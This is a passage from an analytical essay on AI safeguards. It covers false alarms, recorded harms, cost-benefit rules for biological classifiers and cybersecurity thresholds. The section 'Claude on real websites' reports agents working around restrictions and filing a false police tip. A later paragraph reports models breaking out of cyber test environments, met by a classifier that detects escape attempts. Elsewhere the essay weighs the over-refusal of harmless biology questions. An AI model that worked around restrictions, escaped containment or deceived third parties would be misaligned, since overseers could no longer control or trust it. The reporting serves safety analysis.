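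The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint within weeks of the announcement. It objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists but not academics try the full model. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but it rejected the company's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor fixes it. No vendor could fix fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

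Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried most about fake grassroots campaigns, which need many short, varied comments rather than long, consistent articles. He expected someone to reproduce the model within months, but still thought the decision was worthwhile because researchers needed to practice on a case with modest stakes before facing a harder one.

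Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, brings up the episode again in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026). He points out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and accuses them of repeating one routine, "Scare, hype, release", for seven years. His new example is Claude Mythos, which he says Anthropic called too dangerous to release and then put on sale two months later. But he also says Anthropic added guardrails before the sale, so the sale does not show that the warning was false.

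Marcus also calls OpenAI's announcement the "too dangerous to release" post, though that phrase does not appear in it. He retells OpenAI's hedged experiment as a flat prediction that failed. This shows that a critic can use an old warning against a new one, but not how many people believe the new warning less as a result, or whether they would have been skeptical anyway.

### False alarms about tornadoes and floods

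Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms more carefully for weather than for AI. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The usual measure is:

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado ÷ all warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. However, casualty figures cannot show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

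In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents what they had done in a severe storm within the past month. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. If the ratio is in percentage points, as the size of the coefficient (−0.020) suggests, residents of a county with a ratio ten points higher had about 18% lower odds of acting (e^(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82).

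However, about 65% of the same residents rated false alarms as rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual false alarm ratio was over 50% in most areas. Their estimates predicted neither the actual ratio nor their own behavior. False alarms seem unlikely to reduce people's trust if people do not think there have been many. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution in interpreting it.

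A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, and a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether respondents took protective action. People who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to act. But the average ratio was about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. With so many respondents in counties at or near the maximum ratio, the surveys could easily have missed an effect.

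*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region, found that people who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. As in the American surveys, these beliefs had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm ratio.

Experiments can test cause and effect, though the stakes are lower. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer aid recommended salting on some nights, and its rate of false alarms varied between groups.

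Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment with 354 students. They followed the advice less often and earned less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms instead of the normal 64%. The effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly below the normal rate made no significant difference, and very low rates led to worse decisions, perhaps because the aid then did not recommend salting on some nights that froze. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect and Insurance Journal reports it as evidence for one because they are describing different comparisons.

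The costs in this experiment also show why a good warning system can have a high false-alarm ratio. Salting is worthwhile whenever:

chance of freezing × $5,000 > $1,000

If salting a road costs a fifth as much as the damage it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. On nights when the chance is 25%, salting is the right decision, even though no ice will form three times out of four. A developer that guards against a severe but unlikely capability should likewise expect the model to lack that capability most of the time. If it never guards against a capability the model lacks, it is probably waiting too long to act.

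Telling students the probability of freezing helped most, improving compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Another experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found that people were more willing to take precautions when a forecast gave probabilities than when it gave only a recommendation. A flat recommendation conveys false certainty, so each miss does more damage. A forecast that combined a probability with a recommendation did nearly as well as possible.

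Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also help. People who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond to later alarms as well as before, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London. Repeated false alarms are more harmful. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has gone off falsely so many times that one resident told *Nautilus* she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

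### Trust in warnings about AI

A false alarm about AI could matter more or less than a false tornado warning, because the two kinds of warning differ. People find out within the hour whether a tornado has arrived, but they may never learn whether a model could have helped someone make a weapon. There have also been thousands of tornado warnings and few prominent AI warnings. Finally, weather forecasters gain nothing from exaggerating a storm, whereas an AI company may benefit if people think its model is powerful.

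That last difference may matter most. After New Zealand authorities evacuated hundreds of people in Wellington for a storm swell that did little damage, *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) argued that "institutional trust fatigue" was a greater risk than people tiring of warnings. Once people distrust an institution, they treat its precautions as further evidence of incompetence or overreach. Marcus's complaint fits this description because it is about Anthropic's motives as well as its accuracy. So does Khlaaf's charge that the nuclear classifier was security theater.

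Recent polls show widespread distrust of AI, but they do not measure trust in warnings. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported more concern than excitement, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement. People who distrust AI might be more inclined to believe a warning about it. The polls also do not compare people who had heard a false alarm with people who had not, so even if trust fell after the Mythos announcement, the timing could be a coincidence.

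In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about human extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They attribute the failure to causes other than false alarms from developers, such as people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty imagining exponential growth. If they are right, the extinction message would have struggled even without any false alarms.

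There is little sign that specialists now take warnings about biological weapons less seriously. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. In it, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. A single survey cannot show whether the figure would have been higher without earlier false alarms. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its case for joint industry action was weak, but it blamed ambiguous evidence and politics, not a loss of credibility.

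The claim about credibility is therefore plausible but unproven for AI. If the weather research carries over, repeated mistakes, unexplained mistakes and false certainty do more damage than a single mistaken warning. A developer can limit the damage by stating how likely it thinks the capability is and reporting later whether the model had it. For example, Google DeepMind later announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below the threshold after all.

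### The cost of saying nothing

A developer that stays silent until it is certain runs the opposite risk, that the capability appears without warning. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a survey study about tornadoes, found that people who thought the warning system made more errors, counting both false alarms and missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning.

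Missing a disaster may do more lasting damage to credibility than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later reviewers considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière justified, even though the feared eruption did not come. It contrasts this with the failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in Japan (2014) and Whakaari in New Zealand (2019), which led to lasting criticism. These are selected cases, and people died at Ontake and Whakaari, so they do not show how trust would change after a miss that hurt nobody.

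Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice had effects of about the same size on tornado casualties, so forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings or fewer. They would have to make their warnings more accurate, and the equivalent for AI is better testing.

Fear of raising a false alarm can keep people from speaking up. ProPublica reports that some American emergency managers hesitate to send alerts because colleagues have faced a backlash, or lost their jobs, when a predicted disaster did not happen. Ridicule over GPT-2 or Mythos might make AI developers hesitate to give warnings, although no public evidence shows that any have.

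OpenAI describes a milder case of being unprepared in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company first treated GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. A short list of likely misuses would have saved time, without requiring OpenAI to guard against every imaginable one.

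### Recorded harms and the safeguards against them

The same account from OpenAI is the best evidence that a developer's early safeguards can miss the harms that actually occur. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring for GPT-3 mainly around misleading political content, and those for its programming model, Codex, around malicious software. It later stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

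One misaimed safeguard was OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's answers, which it imposed because influence campaigns had traditionally involved people writing long, misleading articles. A trial of longer answers later showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. Zelikman had made much the same point about GPT-2 in 2019.

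The table lists some recorded harms alongside safeguards that address them. The entries are examples, because the public record is not enough for a reliable count.

| Harm | On record | Tests and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues | Usage policies, monitoring and limits on how much users can generate |
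| Sexual deepfakes | Kapoor and colleagues noted documented victims by early 2024 | Content classifiers on hosted services, which people can avoid by running open image models |
| Harm to distressed users | In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him | Refusal training and classifiers for self-harm, which OpenAI had begun developing by 2022 |
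| Agents exceeding their instructions | Anthropic's October 2026 report on actions on real websites | Monitoring of agents and limits on their internet access |
| Biological weapons | Five cases that worried Anthropic in 2026, none a confirmed weapon | Capability thresholds, uplift trials, specialized classifiers and restricted access |

The most formal testing is in the last row. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to distressed users are not among the threat models that METR found most often in developers' policies, so a model can pass the tests for every threshold and still contribute to these harms. OpenAI found in 2022 that academic safety tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some tests measured only one narrow problem, and others used prompts unlike those of real users.

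However, developers do have safeguards against the other harms. These safeguards tend to be routine work by policy and enforcement teams, which attracts less notice than a new safety level. Anyone who compared only capability thresholds with recorded harms would overstate how much developers neglect those harms.

The records are also a poor guide to how much effort each harm deserves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, relies heavily on news coverage, so it is more likely to include one spectacular fraud than thousands of small ones. Lawsuits contain allegations that a court may reject. Developers choose what to put in their misuse reports. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic wrote that its five biology cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats resulting from Claude's help.

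Rare disasters may not appear in any record. If AI added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, but the database would almost certainly show none. It would also show none if models gave attackers no help. The absence of recorded attacks therefore cannot show that biological safeguards are wasted effort, and only tests of capability and uplift can distinguish the two situations.

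### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during the company's own evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called it unacceptable that two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

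None of this required weapons expertise. Haiku is the smallest kind of Claude model, and filling in a web form is an ordinary skill, so a test of dangerous knowledge would not have predicted the false tip. Restricting where the agent could act and having someone watch what it did would have helped. For a safety team deciding what to do next, the case is a good argument for checking ordinary agents in ordinary tasks.

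It does not show that work on absent capabilities caused the lapse. Some of the actions happened during evaluations, so more testing without better containment could have made matters worse. Anthropic has not said that the staff responsible were busy with biological safeguards, or that a lack of resources led it to decide against monitoring these agents.

Some methods also serve both purposes. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Automated reviews of past tests found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic had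 already built classifiers for weapons requests, which presumably made this one easier to build.

### Competition for computing power, staff and attention

The argument that these safeguards take resources from other safety work is weakest for computing power. Anthropic's newer classifiers add so little to the computing power needed to run a model that turning them off would free hardly any for other safety work, and the company could just as easily use what it freed to serve more customers.

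Staff time is scarce, but not everyone who works on one risk can usefully work on another. The organizers of the Active Site trial, for example, would not necessarily be much use to a team that helps distressed users. Engineers who spend six months on a classifier for a capability the model lacks, however, could have spent that time improving one for fraud or self-harm. Whether they would have done so depends on what the company's managers chose to fund.

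Safety work can also serve more than one purpose. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used its classifiers for harmful content to clean the training data of later models. The rate limits it put on GPT-3 to discourage spam helped customers control their spending. A classifier that recognizes only requests about pathogens has fewer such uses, so an auditor should ask which parts of a safeguard would be worth having even when the model lacks the dangerous capability.

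To show that work on one risk had displaced work on another, an outsider would need figures for staff and spending on each, before and after a developer adopted a safeguard. No major developer appears to publish these figures. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a company with an elaborate biology program and a poor record on some other harm had the two compete for resources or made separate decisions about them.

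Only public attention has been studied with good experiments, and the evidence goes against the claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present problems. DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, reports that they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained highly concerned about current harms after reading dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

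A warning about a distant risk sometimes draws attention to a nearer one. Bettelheim and Owens write that warnings in September 2026 about AI destroying humanity were "refocusing attention" on dangerous biological experiments already under way. This is one journalistic observation about a related biological risk, not about fraud or the welfare of users.

The experiments measured what people worried about after reading a text, not how legislators divide a session or a foundation divides its grants. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose between two risks, even if its members worry about both. Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to campaigners assumes a similar choice, since a campaign cannot lead with both job losses and extinction. Risks are therefore most likely to compete where time or money is fixed and the same people decide how to use it.

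## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or drop a safeguard

After writing out the claim, testing the model and assessing the safeguard's drawbacks, an auditor has to decide what to do with the safeguard. Besides keeping or removing it, a developer can narrow it, lift it for verified users, or monitor for dangerous requests without blocking them.

### The options

| Option | What speaks for it | Published example |
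|---|---|---|
| Keep | Tests show uplift, or nobody can rule it out and the cost is low | Anthropic's biology classifiers since Claude Opus 4 |
| Narrow | The danger is real, but most blocked requests are harmless | Anthropic's August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5 |
| Limit access to verified users | Researchers and attackers need the same answers | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for biologists |
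| Monitor without blocking | Uplift is doubtful, and someone can act on a warning in time | Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which flagged conversations for further checks |
| Drop, with a date for retesting | Tests rule out the capability, or equally good help is freely available | None in biology; OpenAI's release of GPT-2 comes closest |

Developers often combine these options, as Anthropic did with blocking, monitoring and exemptions in its ASL-3 safeguards.

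The classifier on Fable 5 is an example of a safeguard that was worth keeping but needed narrowing. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give an attacker capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so the existence of other models didn't justify dropping the classifier. To make it more precise, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic deliberately left a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

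Safeguards of this kind may do little to hinder work outside the fields they cover. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has tighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic gives a protein-design score only for Mythos, so the comparison does not show how much the safeguards hinder protein designers.

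Monitoring lets harmless users get answers while the developer learns who is asking for what. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a report in which the research organization RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs, because together they might see patterns that none of them would recognize alone. But the developer can't take back an answer once the model has given it, so a warning helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker finishes.

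Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. By default, customers who use Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The company is preparing a system that would check conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

No developer appears to have announced that it removed a biological safeguard because tests had ruled out the capability. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its threshold, but still put precautionary safeguards on the next model. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, but it could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had found a dangerous capability. The developer of a hosted model can switch a safeguard back on, but may not know it needs to unless someone tests the model again. A decision to drop a safeguard should therefore include a date for the next test.

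### Verified access for biologists

A vaccine developer and an attacker may send the same request, and no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone. Verified access avoids this problem by checking the person. Marshall and colleagues would give verified researchers access to dual-use biology, and would give a few thoroughly vetted biosecurity specialists access to even the most dangerous material, which they need to test what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards.

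One of OpenAI's programs of this kind, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The program's models can give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

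As part of verification for another program, OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for a verifiable identity, an organizational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, laboratory support and supervised teaching. The form also covers controls against insider misuse, such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee those controls. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end access without a refund.

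OpenAI applies stricter limits to its specialized biology models. When it launched a life-sciences model in April 2026, only selected business customers could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). These customers had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security.

R&D World reported that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, was at first open by invitation only to selected US organizations. By the release of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules, and that users may be able to apply for adjusted safeguards.

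These programs favor people at established institutions. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complains that trusted access seems to be available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. That is one person's experience, but OpenAI's form requires an organization. Independent researchers and scientists at small institutions abroad may therefore still face false refusals even after the developer introduces trusted access to prevent them.

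Verification also checks who people are, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. The 2001 anthrax attacker was probably a senior biodefense researcher, who might well have qualified. Verified access therefore suits a claim about novices, few of whom could pass the checks, better than a claim about experts. OpenAI's concern with insiders suggests that the company knows this.

### The case for guarding early

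Those who favor early safeguards argue that it is hard to prove a capability is absent. Even the Active Site trial, after more than a year of work, was more likely to miss a doubling of the success rate than to detect it. A developer that waits for a conclusive trial will have released several stronger models by the time it has the results.

A model can also become more useful to attackers after its release, as people find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it further. A test at release therefore gives a lower bound on what people will get out of the model, and they may eventually get considerably more.

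Developers of open-weight models who wait for evidence of a dangerous capability usually lose the chance to use the safeguard, because nobody can recall the weights after release. If users of a hosted model discover such a capability, the developer can add a classifier the same week, assuming it has one. The developer of an open model has to anticipate everything people might do with it for as long as copies exist. Data filtering also has to happen before training, when there is no finished model to test.

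Safeguards also take practice to build and run. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover its chats with contractors, a lapse the company disclosed in its August risk report. Contractors are an unlikely source of attacks, so the lapse may have done no harm. But Anthropic had more experience with such classifiers than almost anyone, and a company switching on its first one in an emergency would probably leave larger gaps.

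A developer can correct an unnecessary refusal in the next update, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a missing safeguard allowed. That is a good reason to accept some safeguards against capabilities a model does not have, though it does not show how many to accept or what drawbacks are acceptable.

### The case against guarding early

Opponents can answer that a broad safeguard does certain harm for an uncertain benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 was still refusing 43% of BioTIER's harmless questions in November 2026. The people it turns away include those who develop vaccines and tests, so the safeguard may weaken defenses against the disaster it is meant to prevent.

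The baseline is also already high, because several open models answer most of the dangerous questions in BioTIER and an attacker needs only one of them. Marshall and colleagues call this "safeguard arbitrage" and hope that developers will adopt a common minimum standard. Until they do, one company's caution mainly sends people elsewhere. When Claude refused the chikungunya researchers, the platform they were using sent them elsewhere. Gounder points out that no law required Anthropic to block its five worrying cases, so other companies are free to answer.

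Another objection is that an unspecified threat can justify any safeguard. No developer can completely rule out that a model might help someone do something terrible. If that possibility is enough to justify a safeguard, no test result can justify removing it. Anthropic still found the evidence on biological risk ambiguous nine months after its provisional decision on Opus 4. Google DeepMind put precautions on Gemini 3 Pro despite placing the model below its Critical Capability Level. Each decision may have been sensible, but neither company had published what test result would lead it to lift the safeguards.

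Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate building a safeguard from using it to block people. The need for practice is a reason to write the rules, train the classifier and run it on real traffic without blocking anything, but it is a weak reason to refuse a student's question. The objections about burden and availability are about blocking and apply little to a classifier that only monitors. The remaining dispute is over when to start blocking, which depends on how likely the capability is and how much blocking would achieve.

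### A break-even rule

A simple calculation makes that dispute more precise. A safeguard is worth its cost if:

p × a × u × e × H > C

- p is the chance that the model has the capability.
- a is the number of attempts per year by people who would use the model.
- u is how much the capability adds to the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- e is the share of that added danger that the safeguard stops.
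- H is the harm from one success, in dollars.
- C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including false refusals.

The following inputs are purely illustrative. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, the model adds 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) to each attempt's chance of success, the safeguard stops 80% of this, a success does $1 trillion in damage, and the safeguard costs $50 million a year. If the model certainly had the capability, the safeguard would prevent this much expected harm each year:

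10 × 0.001 × 0.8 × $1 trillion = $8 billion

The safeguard therefore breaks even when p is $50 million ÷ $8 billion, or about 0.6%. To justify dropping it, an auditor would have to be more than 99% sure that the capability was absent.

Now suppose equally capable models are freely available, so this one adds only 0.00001 to each attempt's chance of success. The expected benefit falls to $80 million, and p must exceed about 63%. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs.

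| Change from the first case | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Equal models are freely available (u = 0.00001) | 63% |
| Attackers usually get around the safeguard (e = 0.08) | 6% |
| The safeguard costs $10 million a year | 0.1% |
| A success does $1 billion in damage | No value is high enough |

In the last case, the safeguard would prevent at most $8 million of harm a year, so it would not be worth $50 million even if the model certainly had the capability. It would be worth buying only if it were much cheaper or if attempts were much more common, as they are with fraud.

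The second row can mislead if every developer relies on it, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021. A safeguard that passes only against the older tools is worth having only if other developers adopt it too.

### Where the inputs come from

C is the easiest input to estimate. The hypothetical service in the discussion of false refusals wrongly blocked about 100,000 conversations a year. A cost of $50 million would mean each block cost the user about $500. That is far too high for a homework question but could be too low for a research team that has to start again with another model.

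Uplift trials provide some evidence about u, but the trial task is only part of an attack. Suppose that one in 50 people who completed the Active Site laboratory tasks would go on to cause a disaster. A gain of five percentage points in the laboratory would then make u 0.001 (0.05 × 1/50), the same as in the first case. The trial could not rule out a gain of that size, so even its results would not have settled the decision with these inputs.

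The number of attempts is mostly a guess. Anthropic's five worrying cases are the best public evidence from a developer's own traffic, and none is a confirmed attempt to make a weapon.

The share of attempts that a safeguard stops depends on the attacker. The RAND report that ScholarPeer describes sorts attackers into six types, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states with research programs close to those of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but a state program can mostly get around such obstacles and has to be deterred instead. An auditor might therefore do a separate calculation for each, using a share of 0.8 for novices and almost zero for states.

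RAND's analysts propose nine overlapping defenses. If suppliers refuse to sell DNA for dangerous viruses to unknown customers, for example, many attempts will fail regardless of the model's answers. The auditor should estimate u with those other defenses in place. Otherwise the auditor will credit the safeguard with stopping attacks that another defense would have stopped. If attackers can switch to a rival model, the auditor should reduce either u or e, depending on their definitions, but not both.

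### Comparing a broad safeguard with a narrow one

A safeguard can pass the break-even test and still be much broader than it should be. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a broad classifier stops 80% of the added danger and costs $50 million a year, while a narrow one stops 78% and costs $10 million. With the other inputs from the first case, the broad one breaks even at a 0.6% chance that the model has the capability and the narrow one at about 0.1%, so both look worthwhile for a model with a 5% chance.

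The real choice is whether the last two percentage points of protection are worth another $40 million. If the capability were certain, they would prevent:

10 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $1 trillion = $200 million

The broad version is therefore better only if p is above 20% ($40 million ÷ $200 million). At 5%, the developer should use the narrow one. An auditor can make the same comparison for the other options by asking what blocking adds to monitoring, or what refusing verified researchers adds to refusing everyone else.

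Asking what a change to a safeguard adds is a stricter test than asking whether the safeguard is better than nothing, and published evidence could help most with this test. Benchmarks such as BioTIER report how many dangerous and harmless requests a model refuses before and after a change. By that measure, the stricter filter on Opus 5.5 in October 2026 brought almost no benefit.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

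The rule's obvious weakness is that a large enough H can justify any safeguard. Suppose someone claims that a model might help kill all 8 billion people, and values each life at $10 million. H is then $80,000 trillion, and with the other inputs unchanged, the safeguard breaks even when p is about one in 13 million. No test could show that a capability is less likely than that. Philosophers call extreme versions of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets someone's wallet by promising an enormous reward that the person cannot rule out.

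The rule's first case is different. At the break-even point, the safeguard would prevent about one disaster in 20,000 years, and people do plan for events that rare when the damage would be great enough. A p of 0.6% is also high enough for evidence to matter. A good set of tests might lower an auditor's estimate from 5% to 1%, but could hardly lower anyone's from one in 10 million to one in 20 million.

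When p is extremely small, a safeguard's side effects can matter as much as its intended effect. In the extinction example, a safeguard at the break-even point lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by about one in 1.6 billion. If its false refusals had the same yearly chance of delaying a vaccine or treatment that would have prevented the disaster, the two effects would cancel out. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer blocking to answering.

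The same reasoning would support a safeguard against every other catastrophe anyone can describe. A thousand such safeguards at $50 million each would cost $50 billion a year. A developer cannot pay for them all, so it has to compare them, and those supported by some evidence rank above those with none.

In practice, an auditor should count a danger only if there is a written threat model and a test whose result could raise or lower p. This excludes the mugger, but the rule itself does not imply this restriction, which will also exclude some real dangers that at first have neither a threat model nor a test. Monitoring and a small research budget are a reasonable response to those dangers, since they are much less burdensome than blocking and may produce the missing evidence.

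### What experts forecast

Expert forecasts are another check on the inputs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities and that governments and companies had taken certain precautions.

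| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 90% of the added risk. That reduction is for all the safeguards combined. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The figures in the table do not show how much a developer's own measures would contribute.

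The experts' forecast of 0.95 percentage points a year happens to be close to the result from the illustrative inputs, where ten attempts with an added success rate of 0.001 give a 1% chance of disaster each year. But the experts were imagining a model that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, which is far beyond anything an uplift trial has shown. If their estimate is used, p must be the chance that the model has that capability, rather than the chance that it helps a little.

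The 1.5% forecast is harder to interpret, because its condition had already been met. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could do it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. Yet in a later survey of 77 forecasters, Parry and colleagues found a median of 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of a disaster. Even so, the result suggests that people think a test score raises the risk more when it is hypothetical than when a model has achieved it.

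The median fell slightly once the forecasters learned the result of the Active Site trial. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted that result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters also considered what a repeat of the trial with newer models might find. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks and 5% of the others did, the median forecast of a disaster would be 0.7%. If half of the people with AI completed them, the median would be 1.3%.

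These answers can replace two of the guesses in the rule. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% gives a × u = 0.004. With the other inputs from the first case, the safeguard would break even if the chance of such a capability were about 1.6%. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, so most of them thought a result of 25% unlikely. A developer might still put the chance above 1.6%.

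Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. At $1 trillion per disaster, the lower figure implies expected harm of $50 million a year from all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents. Someone who accepted that figure and did not expect AI to change the risk would reject a $50 million safeguard unless it prevented every such outbreak. At the higher figure, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and the same safeguard would pay for itself by preventing one outbreak in 200.

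## Repeating the test as models improve: the case of cybersecurity

A finding that a model lacks a capability applies to one model, tested with the tools and methods of the time. In cybersecurity, such findings have gone out of date quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI placed existing frontier models well below its "High" threshold for hacking. Six months later, it could not rule out that its newest model had reached that threshold. In September 2026, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above.

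### From well below the threshold to "High"

A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. It could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests flaw-finding with professional capture-the-flag challenges, complete attacks with simulated networks, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. A model has to do well on all three tests to count as "High", but doing so does not prove that it is.

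When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss in August 2025, neither it nor the stronger o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers expected a security professional could have broken into all five. The table shows how OpenAI's later models did on similar tests.

| Date | Model | Simulated networks solved | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss, after extra training in hacking | 0 of 5 | Below "High" |
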